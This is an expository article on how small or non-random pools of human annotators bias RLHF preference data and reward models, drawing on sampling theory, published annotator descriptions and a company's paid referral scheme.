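# How a narrow pool of annotators shapes learned preference models: an analysis from sampling theory

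## How preference models are trained and how people are sampled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of model responses. People called annotators compare responses and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives each response a score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Some annotators are paid workers and others are ordinary chatbot users. All the annotators for one dataset make up its pool.

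The pool of annotators can be very small compared with the number of people who use the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the team for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, as about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Whether 40 people's choices can represent everyone else's is a sampling question, and survey statisticians have answered much of it. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, and warn that a narrow choice of annotators can amplify bias in the models that learn from the dataset.

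### From choices to scores to a trained model

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide RLHF into three processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the policy (the language model being trained). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this as the standard procedure, preceded by a stage in which developers fine-tune the language model by supervised learning.

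The feedback consists of preference labels, each recording one annotator's choice between two responses to the same prompt. Developers often collect several labels at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank 4 to 9 responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Their reward-model dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, they usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so for most pairs nobody knows whether a second contractor would have chosen differently. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

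To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in two steps. Suppose each response $i$ has a positive "strength" $p_i$, and that people prefer $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Now write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number. The probability becomes

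$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

or, turned round,

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = r_i - r_j.$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If the difference is 0, choices split evenly. If it is 1, the higher-scoring response is chosen 73% of the time, and if it is 2, 88% of the time. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

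Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded labels likely. Each label adds a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})})$, which is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher and grows when the rejected response scores higher. Suppose many annotators judge the same pair, and a share $p$ of them choose the first response. If the scores can take any value, setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives $\sigma(d)=p$, where $d$ is the first response's score minus the second's and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The best-fitting gap is therefore the log-odds of the pool's choice rate, and the loss doesn't take into account what anyone outside the pool would choose. A real reward model only approximates this gap because it shares its parameters across thousands of prompts.

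The loss also doesn't depend on why people disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of a shared truth. If 55% of choices favor one response, the score gap is the same whether every annotator wavers or two camps hold steady, opposed views.

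Then comes the policy. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses $y$ to prompts $x$. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$; KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have drifted apart. The penalty was already part of the method in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Ouyang and colleagues give a reason for it: without a brake, the policy over-optimises the reward model. The optimisation strength $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores, and a larger $\beta$ means a harder push. (Many papers, including these two, attach $\beta$ to the penalty itself, so that it runs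 the other way.)

If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so a small skew in the scores can become a large one in behaviour. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, but the labels still come from the same annotators.

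### Two groups that disagree

An invented example makes the quantities easier to follow. Suppose the developers want a model to reflect a population that is half group A and half group B. On most prompts the groups agree. On one disputed kind of prompt, where the model can give either a direct response or a cautious one, a member of A prefers the direct response with probability 0.8 and a member of B with probability 0.3. Across the population the rate is

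$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55,$$

and the score gap that matches it is $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20 in favour of the direct response.

If a share $a$ of the labels comes from group A, the expected rate of choosing the direct response is $0.3 + 0.5a$. Each ten-point increase in A's share makes directness look five points more popular, so a pool that is 80% A gives a rate of 0.70. If less than 40% of the labels come from A, the rate drops below one half and the reward model learns to rank the cautious response first, even though most choices in the population would favor the direct one.

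### Bias, variance and the size of the pool

The target population is the people whose preferences the developers want the dataset to represent, here the even mix of A and B. Halpern and colleagues accordingly define the quantity of interest as the probability that a randomly drawn member of this population prefers one response to the other. They also point out that a reward model has to generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users. Sampling theory is relevant to the third kind of generalisation.

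The central concept in sampling theory is the selection probability, a person's chance of entering the sample. Salganik and Heckathorn (2004) explain that standard methods require the researcher to know this probability for everyone in the sample, which usually requires a sampling frame, a list of all members of the population. In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance. If the chances are unequal but known, the researcher can correct for this by giving more weight to people who were less likely to be selected. If they're unknown, as they generally are for annotators, weighting isn't guaranteed to correct for the differences.

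An estimate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is the scatter that comes from drawing one set of people rather than another. If 100 randomly chosen members of the example population give one label each, the observed rate will typically miss 0.55 by about 5 percentage points; with 10,000 people, the typical miss is half a point. Bias is an error that stays the same from draw to draw. If 10,000 people from the pool that is 80% A give one label each, the observed rate will also be steady to within half a point, but around 0.70. More labels from that pool reduce the variance but not the bias. In mean squared error (variance plus the square of the bias), an unlimited number of them does no better than one label each from 11 people drawn at random from the population.

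Something similar happened in real surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. By May 2021, a survey on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, whom the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses, was about 4 points off, and its margin of error contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey carried as much information about national uptake as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

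They explain the result with an exact identity:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y.$$

$N$ is the size of the population, $n$ is the size of the sample, and $\sigma_Y$ is the spread of answers in the population. The term $\rho$ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Random selection keeps $\rho$ very close to zero. When something else decides who answers, $\rho$ can be small and still produce a large error. If the example population has a million members and 1,000 labels come from the pool that is 80% A, the 15-point error corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0095. Because the square root depends on $n$ relative to $N$, enlarging the sample helps little until it covers a sizeable part of the population, which no annotator pool does.

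Bradley and colleagues could compute $\rho$ only because the government had counted the vaccinations. Nobody has counted how many people prefer direct answers, so developers have to rely on weaker checks. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the held-out labelers (69.6%) than on those used for training (72.4%). The team also hired new labelers who had contributed no training data, and these preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate as the original labelers. This is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. But the new labelers came from the same vendors as the old ones, so the test would not have detected a bias in the vendors' workforce. Ouyang and colleagues call their labelers "clearly not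 representative" of the people who would use and be affected by the models.

### Sampling by referral

Some populations have no sampling frame. Heckathorn (1997) proposed respondent-driven sampling for hidden populations, which have no frame and whose members may also put themselves at risk by admitting membership. Injecting drug users are a standard case. Gile and Handcock (2010) describe the procedure. Researchers start with a few members they already know, called seeds, and give each a small fixed number of coupons to pass on to acquaintances in the same population. Those who bring in a coupon form the first wave and receive coupons to recruit the second. Participants are usually paid for taking part and for each successful recruit. They also report how many members of the population they know, which researchers use to estimate selection probabilities. Researchers hope that after enough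 waves the sample no longer depends much on the seeds. Gile and Handcock found in simulations that typical studies probably run too few waves to achieve this, and that the estimates become inaccurate when people favour certain acquaintances in handing out coupons.

### How far the comparison with annotators goes

The comparison is literal when a labelling company pays its workers to refer other workers. The first hires are seeds, the people they refer are a wave, and payment motivates the referrals, as in a health survey. Even then, the company probably lacks some of the data needed for the statistics. It needs to know who referred whom to pay the bonus, but it has no comparable reason to limit the number of referrals or ask each worker how many eligible people they know. The usual estimators depend on that number of eligible contacts. The results about referral samples also come mostly from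 health surveys and simulations. Nobody appears to have applied the estimators to a reward model's annotators, so applying a figure from those studies to annotators is an inference, even in the literal case.

Hiring annotators through a vendor is only analogous to referral sampling. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a preference dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. This pool is far broader than InstructGPT's, but all of its annotators came through a single labelling platform. Anthropic, in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, also reports engaging workers through data work platforms for tasks that include "preference selection". Such a pool may have no referral chain, but like a referral sample, it has a common source and unknown selection probabilities. Screening can tie those probabilities to the preferences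 themselves, as when Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. The arithmetic of bias applies in all these cases, but formulas that need referral waves and counts of acquaintances don't.

Users who give feedback inside a product select themselves, first by using it and then by choosing to click. Lambert notes that applications now commonly collect preferences this way, though some use them for training and others only for evaluation. He also says the balance between human and AI-generated preference data in the latest models is unknown, so human sampling may account for only part of what a current reward model learns. Referral can also bias which users are included. During most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist whose "initial seeds" were its own employees, which Ouyang and colleagues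 say biased the group towards those employees' networks. These customers supplied prompts rather than labels, but the bias arises through the same referral mechanism that Heckathorn set out to control.

Unlike someone surveying a hidden population, a developer whose target is a product's registered users has a sampling frame, the list of accounts, and could invite people from it at random. The Facebook vaccine survey drew its invitations this way from the site's active users. Random invitations would be better than taking whoever turns up, though they would leave out everyone without an account, and people could still choose not to reply.

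## Stating whose preferences the data stand for and recording who gave them

Whether a pool is too narrow depends on whose preferences the labels are meant to represent. Forty contractors are a poor sample of everyone who uses a chatbot, but they may be enough to apply the developers' own standards to prompts the developers have no time to read.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment by choosing as the designers would. They can provide evidence, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community finds a phrase offensive. Or they can hold authority, meaning that the designers should act on their choices because the annotators represent the public, not because the choices are likely to be correct. Coyne finds all three roles in published work, but developers rarely say which one they intend.

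### What each role means for recruitment

If annotators extend the designers' judgment, the target population is the designers, so it makes sense to recruit people who agree with them and to let the designers overrule any label they think is wrong. Coyne calls worries about an unrepresentative pool "simply misplaced" in this case. A small hand-picked team may do better than a large random sample, since the designers can train its members and answer their questions. One can still object that a few employees shouldn't decide how a widely used model behaves, and Coyne grants that using annotators this way risks elitism and paternalism. He argues in its defence that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people and remains responsible for any harm.

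Evidence about facts has to come from people who know the facts. For a question about medication doses, a few pharmacists would probably be more useful than a thousand randomly chosen adults. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if annotators make their mistakes independently and each is right more often than not. For example, if 11 such annotators are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. Variety also helps, because people in different circumstances notice different harms, but groups don't need to be represented in proportion to their size.

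Collecting evidence about a population's preferences is much like running a poll. Developers can sample the population or look for people who are unusually good at judging what others think. Either way, the goal is to measure what share of people prefer each response. If the population splits 55 to 45, a majority vote that marks one response as correct discards the information about how closely people were divided.

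The authority role has the strictest requirements. Coyne argues that annotators can acquire authority only as a random or representative group, a "mini-legislature", and that the company probably also has to consent to being bound by them. Reweighting a convenient pool therefore seems less helpful here, because even if the weights correct the estimate, they don't give the excluded people a part in the decision. One objection is that annotators can't have authority over the designers who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep their distance from them. This works only if the company also keeps its distance, and he concedes that companies seldom consent explicitly. In jury learning, one of his examples of the authority role, the practitioner decides which groups' labels count and in what proportion, and so keeps much of the authority.

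The roles also call for different checks on the labels, as Coyne sets out:

| Role | Whom to recruit | Suitable check | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who choose as the designers would | Comparison with the designers' own labels | As noise; a majority is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | Mostly as error; a majority is usually enough |
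| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of the population's views | Neither of the above | As part of the answer; keep the shares |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither of the above | By a rule that needs its own moral defence |

Problems arise when developers mix the roles. Developers who want to learn a community's standards work against that aim if they remove annotators who disagree with the researchers. Vague instructions can cause similar problems, because an annotator told only to make sure responses are harmless may apply company policy, personal conviction or a guess about public opinion. Coyne suggests this partly explains why annotators often disagree, though he says researchers still need to test how instructions affect annotators' choices.

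A single dataset can also need more than one pool. Coyne would leave a model's tone to its designers, put questions about doses to people with relevant knowledge, consult community standards on offensive song lyrics, and let representatives decide whether the model should take sides in political controversies. He recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, which costs more and leaves open how to weigh one quality against another. The same 40 people could therefore be a good pool for one kind of prompt and a bad one for another.

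### InstructGPT: choosing people who agree with the researchers

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgment, and Ouyang and colleagues largely describe it that way too. They write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team of labelers small to make this communication easier.

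The researchers selected labelers on four criteria. The first two were how closely candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and when ranking model responses. The third was the researchers' grade for candidates' written responses to sensitive prompts, and the fourth was which topics or cultural groups candidates said they felt able to judge. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but the researchers applied them loosely. They used the self-assessment to build a team that could recognise offence to many different groups. Coyne sees a minor conflict here, because labelers serve as independent sources of evidence under the self-assessment but as stand-ins for the researchers under the agreement tests.

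How much an agreement test changes a pool depends on the test's questions. In the earlier example, members of group A choose the direct response 80% of the time and members of group B 30% of the time. Suppose that the researchers always choose the direct response, that half the applicants come from each group, and that applicants must match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 questions. Suppose also that every applicant matches the researchers 90% of the time on undisputed questions.

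- If 4 of the 20 questions are disputed, about 98% of A's applicants pass and 78% of B's. The pool becomes 56% A, and its rate of choosing the direct response rises from 0.55 to 0.58.
- If 10 are disputed, 93% of A's applicants pass and only 7% of B's. The pool becomes 93% A, and the rate rises to 0.76.

The screening test for InstructGPT's labelers leaned towards sensitive material, where people probably disagree more than usual. Some evidence suggests that the screening didn't do much damage. OpenAI later hired labelers who hadn't taken the test to check the results, and they favoured InstructGPT about as often as the original team did. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% within the screened team, so screening doesn't seem to have produced an unusually uniform group. But this check concerned which model was better overall, so it could easily miss a shift on disputed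 prompts. Those prompts were probably a minority, since labelers marked only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content.

Only 19 labelers answered the demographic survey, so each accounts for about five percentage points. About three quarters of them were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. These figures are easy to misread. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what AI companies publish about their training, reports that 53% of the labelers were based in Southeast Asia, but in the original table 53% is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian.

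### Anthropic: most of the labels from about 20 people

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't filter workers by agreement. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Coyne classes this dataset as evidence, although the researchers also discussed difficult cases with workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' views into the workers'.

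This pool became narrow in a different way. Anthropic recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only those with its "Masters" qualification. The team had also tried workers from other countries and thought their data were considerably worse, but it based this impression on spot checks, not a systematic study. It then assessed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who together had supplied about 80% of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well joined freelancers from another marketplace, Upwork, in a "select" group of about 30 who regularly received the high-priority tasks.

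The dataset sizes in the paper add up to about 162,000 comparisons. If the 80% share held throughout, those 20 people made about 6,500 comparisons each, on average. This is a rough estimate because the workforce changed during the project.

Pay also affected who supplied most of the comparisons. The select group had about as many MTurk workers as Upwork freelancers, but the MTurk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of a week's comparisons. They took on more work, and they were paid per task, which rewarded speed, while the freelancers were paid by the hour.

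The active group also differed from the wider one in age. In Anthropic's survey, 39% of the 115 general workers were 45 or older, compared with 11% of the 28 select workers. Age was not part of the selection process as described, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Some of the gap may come from hiring through Upwork.

A count of annotators can therefore be misleading. Suppose a pool has 50 members of group A and 50 of group B, which matches the target population exactly. Twenty of the 100 people supply 80% of the labels, and 14 of those 20 belong to A. Group A then supplies

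$$0.8 \times \frac{14}{20} + 0.2 \times \frac{36}{80} = 0.65$$

of the labels, and the expected rate of choosing the direct response is about 0.63 instead of 0.55. Such concentration also makes the estimate less precise than the number of labels suggests.

### Platforms and volunteers

Researchers now often recruit annotators through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies, and screen them with its filters. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people there, requiring fluent English and a minimum approval rate, the share of a person's past submissions that clients accepted. Both filters have a practical purpose, but if earlier clients favoured work that agreed with their own answers, the approval filter can unintentionally resemble InstructGPT's test.

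Platforms make it easy to spread the work. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected judgments about whether AI agents leak private information. They gave each annotator six items per assignment and received 3,516 annotations from 599 people, an average of just under six each, so no small group could dominate as one did at Anthropic. They then used an AI model to find low-quality written explanations, and removed all of an annotator's labels when a manual check confirmed that the person's work was poor. This protects quality, but it could also remove people who have clear preferences and explain them badly.

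A volunteer site can attract far more people but record almost nothing about them. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes and had more than 300,000 unique visitors. To protect privacy and encourage participation, the site requires no account and keeps only short-term session identifiers. These don't show how many votes one person cast over several months, so nobody can check whether a few enthusiasts cast most of the votes.

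Termignon and colleagues take the lack of payment as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous public engagement, which is doubtful for part of the data. Schools and universities use the site widely, and the team expects a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. A pupil who votes because a teacher has set the exercise isn't a spontaneous volunteer, and a whole class arrives together. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection and the make-up of the users affect the site's model rankings. The school traffic is useful to a developer who wants to know what French students prefer, but it biases the data for one who wants to represent French adults. A record of how each voter arrived would help to measure that bias.

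### What the laboratories disclose

Outsiders mostly can't do even this much analysis for the largest commercial models. Chalkidis examined public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. Most of the useful information dated from 2022 and 2023, after which disclosure fell sharply or stopped. He found nothing about how OpenAI hired or selected annotators for GPT-4 or later models, or about how Google and Alibaba selected them for Gemma and Qwen. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but not how many people made them or who they were.

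A company that doesn't describe its annotator pool could still have a broad, carefully sampled one and be withholding the details to protect a competitive advantage. Chalkidis also suggests more ordinary explanations for the lack of reporting, including a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and greater use of model-generated data.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that every company in the 2023 edition was opaque about data labour, and that by the May 2024 edition several had stated that they used no human labour to create training data. If a model makes the choices instead of people, it still matters whose preferences that model applies.

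### When a model does the judging

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the responses in place of an annotator. A variant called Constitutional AI gives this judge a list of written principles to apply. People still determine the preferences, but they do so earlier, by writing the judge's instructions or shaping the judge itself, and there may be far fewer of them. In Coyne's analysis, the designers who choose the principles are extending their own judgment, while the judge's understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from the vast body of text it was trained on. If developers also trained the judge on preference labels, the annotators who supplied those labels can influence its choices too.

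Collecting more labels doesn't widen this pool. If the designers instruct a judge to prefer caution whenever a prompt is sensitive, the rate of choosing the direct response on the disputed prompts in the example could fall from 0.55 to nearly zero. A million more judgments from that judge would give the same result.

One advantage of written principles is that outsiders can read them, criticise them and propose changes, which is much harder with the unstated tastes of 40 contractors. Developers can also ask other people to write them. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public, not the designers, chose the principles. Chalkidis notes that the participants were 1,000 adults, all in the United States. Developers who ask people to write principles therefore still have to choose a target population and sample from it.

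Tamber and colleagues combine human and AI judgment. When their AI judge scores a new response, it uses human annotators' preferences on the same prompt and the reasons for them. However, the team had first used three models to screen the pairs of responses that annotators would compare, keeping a pair only if, among other conditions, a majority of the models' comparisons favoured the same response. Annotators therefore never judged pairs without such a majority, which may have included some of the pairs on which people differ most.

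Developers who release a dataset with AI-generated labels should identify the judge model and its version, include its full instructions, and name the people who wrote them. They should also describe, as far as they know, where any preference labels used to train the judge came from.

### What to record about each annotator

Developers can collect most of the information about a pool cheaply while they are recruiting, and it's often impossible to recover later. Seven fields would cover the analyses that sampling theory makes possible:

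| Field | What to store | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | A random code that stays the same across sessions | Any way to connect a person's labels |
| Recruitment route | The vendor, platform, school or invitation, with the date | Comparisons between people from different sources |
| Referrer | The code of whoever referred this person, or a note that nobody did | The chains of referral |
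| Filters passed | Each test and threshold, and how many people failed | The effect of screening on the pool |
| Labels per person | A count for each kind of prompt | The influence of heavy contributors |
| Group traits | Characteristics likely to affect the choices, linked to the identifier | Comparison with the target population |
| Refusals | Declined invitations, skipped prompts, and discarded labels or people | Any sign of whose preferences are missing |

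The referrer field will be empty for many pools. It matters most where companies pay workers for referrals, and these companies already have a reason to track who referred whom.

Group traits such as age and nationality are harder to record alongside labels. OpenAI and Anthropic both surveyed their annotators anonymously, which protected the workers but prevented anyone from matching their answers to their labels. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes an earlier OpenAI project, has the same gap. Each labeler had a separate profile on the project's website, but the demographic survey, which 21 of them answered, was anonymous. A random code could link survey answers to labels without using names. Even then, publishing nationality beside each label could identify people in a small pool. The InstructGPT survey, for example, had only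 one Zimbabwean respondent and one Uruguayan. Developers could keep the detailed record internally and release broader categories.

Developers also have to decide which traits to ask about. Arzberger and colleagues argue that fixed demographic fields, which datasets such as Community Alignment attach to their labels, don't show which parts of a person's background mattered to a particular judgment. They asked annotators to name the parts of their identity that felt relevant each time they judged whether a text was fair. The answers were richer than a standard form would give, but two rounds of judgments took 32 minutes on average, and some participants found the emotional exposure burdensome. The method is too slow for a large dataset, but developers could use it on a small sample to find out which traits to ask everyone about.

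Refusals are the easiest field to forget because normal data cleaning deletes them. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to skip very unclear prompts, and they dropped ties between responses. Bai and colleagues excluded comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they can change each group's share of the labels. Suppose that A and B start with equal numbers of labels, that A's members always have strong preferences, and that half of B's labels are weak whichever response they favour. If the developers drop the weak labels, two thirds of the remaining labels come from A, and the rate of choosing the direct response rises from 0.55 to 0.63. If they keep a record of each discarded label and the reason for discarding it, they can calculate the rate with and without those labels.

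## How first recruits and referrals shape the pool

At least one large supplier of annotators, Mercor, recruits partly by paying people to refer others. It provides AI companies with specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers, and advertises more than 100,000 experts. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, Mercor already had a network of such specialists when laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came to need them for RLHF.

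### How Mercor pays for referrals

Under Mercor's *Referral Policy and FAQs*, a referrer receives 20% of what the new recruit earns, up to a cap. For hourly work, the cap is four times the hourly rate of the first job the recruit accepts, so a referrer usually reaches it after the recruit works about 20 hours. Mercor's advertisement for the scheme, *Know great people?*, lists rewards of $250 to $15,000 per referral, depending on the role and its seniority.

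Mercor limits referrals only loosely, allowing up to 100 people to sign up or apply through a referrer's link in any 30 days. Referrers can also upload their LinkedIn contacts, see which ones match open jobs, and ask Mercor to approach them. Mercor's *Refer someone* also describes vouching, in which the referrer writes a short endorsement and the team choosing candidates sees a tag beside the person's name.

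Health surveys limit referrals much more strictly. *Network Model-Assisted Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2018) reports that surveys usually start with 3 to 12 seeds and give each participant two or three coupons. Some give out more. For *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda*, researchers issued 1,706 coupons and got 455 back. Only the 14 seeds could take part without a coupon, so there were at most 469 participants, who received more than three coupons each on average. Mercor's nearest equivalent is a fast-track option that lets selected experts recommend three people each week, but the quota renews on Mondays and they can still use the ordinary link.

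Mercor's description of the scheme doesn't give the share of its experts who were referred, but the advertisement claims that referred people are ten times more likely to be hired. If that means ten times more likely than other applicants, referrals could make up a large share of the workforce even if few applicants were referred. If 5% of applicants were referred, they would make up 34% of those hired, and if 10% were, 53%. The advertisement gives no figures to support the claim, which also doesn't mean that a referral makes a given person ten times more likely to get the job, since referrers may mostly choose people whom Mercor would have hired anyway.

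Some of this work also doesn't involve preference labels. In its guidance on how contractors may describe their jobs in public, Mercor uses the example of inventing coding problems that models can't solve and writing the answers the models should have given. We also can't tell from one company's scheme how common paid referral is among its competitors.

A survey rewards a participant for any eligible person who turns up, but Mercor pays a referrer only if the recruit is hired and starts work, which gives referrers a reason to think about whom Mercor will want. The company suggests referring people with doctorates, medical degrees or law licences, among others, and preferably people the referrer has worked with. Unlike survey participants who recruit others, referrers don't have to work for Mercor themselves, so a referral chain can pass through someone who never labels anything. They may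 also advertise roles publicly, so the recruit can be a stranger.

Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions* allow the company to find candidates through its own searches and recruiting agencies. These candidates, and anyone who applies unprompted, are seeds in sampling terms. For everyone else, Mercor credits only the first person who referred them, so its records should form a tree like a survey's, with one recruiter per recruit. The tree will have gaps because Mercor doesn't record a referral if the referrer has used up the month's 100 sign-ups, or if nobody claims it within about a week of the recruit creating an account. Some people who look like seeds in the records were therefore referred.

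### A referral chain as a random walk

To work out who ends up in a referral sample, statisticians usually start with a random walk, a simplified chain in which each participant refers one person, picked at random from their eligible contacts. In this model, set out by Gile and Handcock, contacts are mutual, so if Ana can refer Ben, Ben can refer Ana. If person $i$ has $d_i$ contacts, each contact has a $1/d_i$ chance of being the next recruit.

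People with many contacts come up more often because more people can refer them. In the long run, a person's chance of being the next recruit is exactly proportional to their number of contacts. To see why, let $D$ be the sum of everyone's contacts, and suppose that the current participant is person $i$ with probability $d_i/D$. Person $j$ comes next if the current participant is one of $j$'s contacts and happens to pick $j$. Each contact of $j$ therefore adds

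$$\frac{d_i}{D} \times \frac{1}{d_i} = \frac{1}{D}$$

to $j$'s chance of being next. Person $j$ has $d_j$ contacts, so the total is $d_j/D$. The probabilities after the referral are the same as they were before it, and further referrals leave them unchanged. If some path of contacts connects every pair of people, and at least three people all know one another, the walk approaches these probabilities wherever it starts.

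Once the selection probabilities are known, the correction is the usual one of giving less weight to people who were more likely to enter. Volz and Heckathorn proposed the version for referral samples in 2008. If $y_i$ is 1 when person $i$ chooses the direct response and 0 otherwise, their estimate of the population's rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i y_i/d_i}{\sum_i 1/d_i},$$

where both sums run over the people in the sample and $d_i$ is the number of contacts each of them reports.

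In the earlier example, groups A and B are the same size, and members of A choose the direct response 80% of the time and members of B 30%. If each member of A has 20 eligible contacts and each member of B has 10, a long referral chain will contain two members of A for every member of B, and the raw rate of choosing the direct response will be about 0.63 instead of 0.55. Weighting each person by one over their number of contacts corrects this. In a sample of 20 people from A and 10 from B, the weights add up to $20/20 = 1$ for A and $10/10 = 1$ for B, so the two groups count equally and the expected estimate is 0.55.

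The correction assumes that contacts are mutual, but professional contacts often aren't. A junior doctor might refer a well-known surgeon who wouldn't think of referring the junior doctor. Sepulveda-Peñaloza and Beaudry (2025), in *Partially Directed Configuration Model with Homophily and Respondent-Driven Sampling*, explain that when ties run one way, the relevant count is roughly the number of people who would name a participant, not the number the participant would name. The surgeon can count the people he or she would name but may have little idea how many would name him or her.

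The formula also has no term for the seeds. It works if the chain has run long enough that the choice of seeds no longer matters, but referral chains can be much too short for that.

### How long a seed's influence lasts

Homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves, is what keeps a seed's influence alive. Suppose that everyone in the example has the same number of contacts and that each person refers within their own group with probability 0.9. If a share $a_k$ of the people in wave $k$ belongs to A, the expected share in the next wave is

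$$a_{k+1} = 0.9\,a_k + 0.1\,(1-a_k) = 0.1 + 0.8\,a_k.$$

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives $a_{k+1} - 0.5 = 0.8\,(a_k - 0.5)$, so each wave keeps 80% of the previous wave's imbalance. The 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the matrix of referral probabilities,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the even mix, which referral leaves unchanged. The second is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, the difference between an A member's and a B member's chance of referring someone from A. With random mixing, it would be 0 and the first wave of referrals would already be balanced. If nobody referred outside their own group, it would be 1 and the imbalance would never shrink.

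If the seed belongs to A, the expected share of A in wave $k$ is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^k$. When every participant refers two people, the first waves look like this:

| Wave | People | A's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the seed) | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 82% |
| 3 | 8 | 75.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 70.5% |
| All | 31 | 75.5% |

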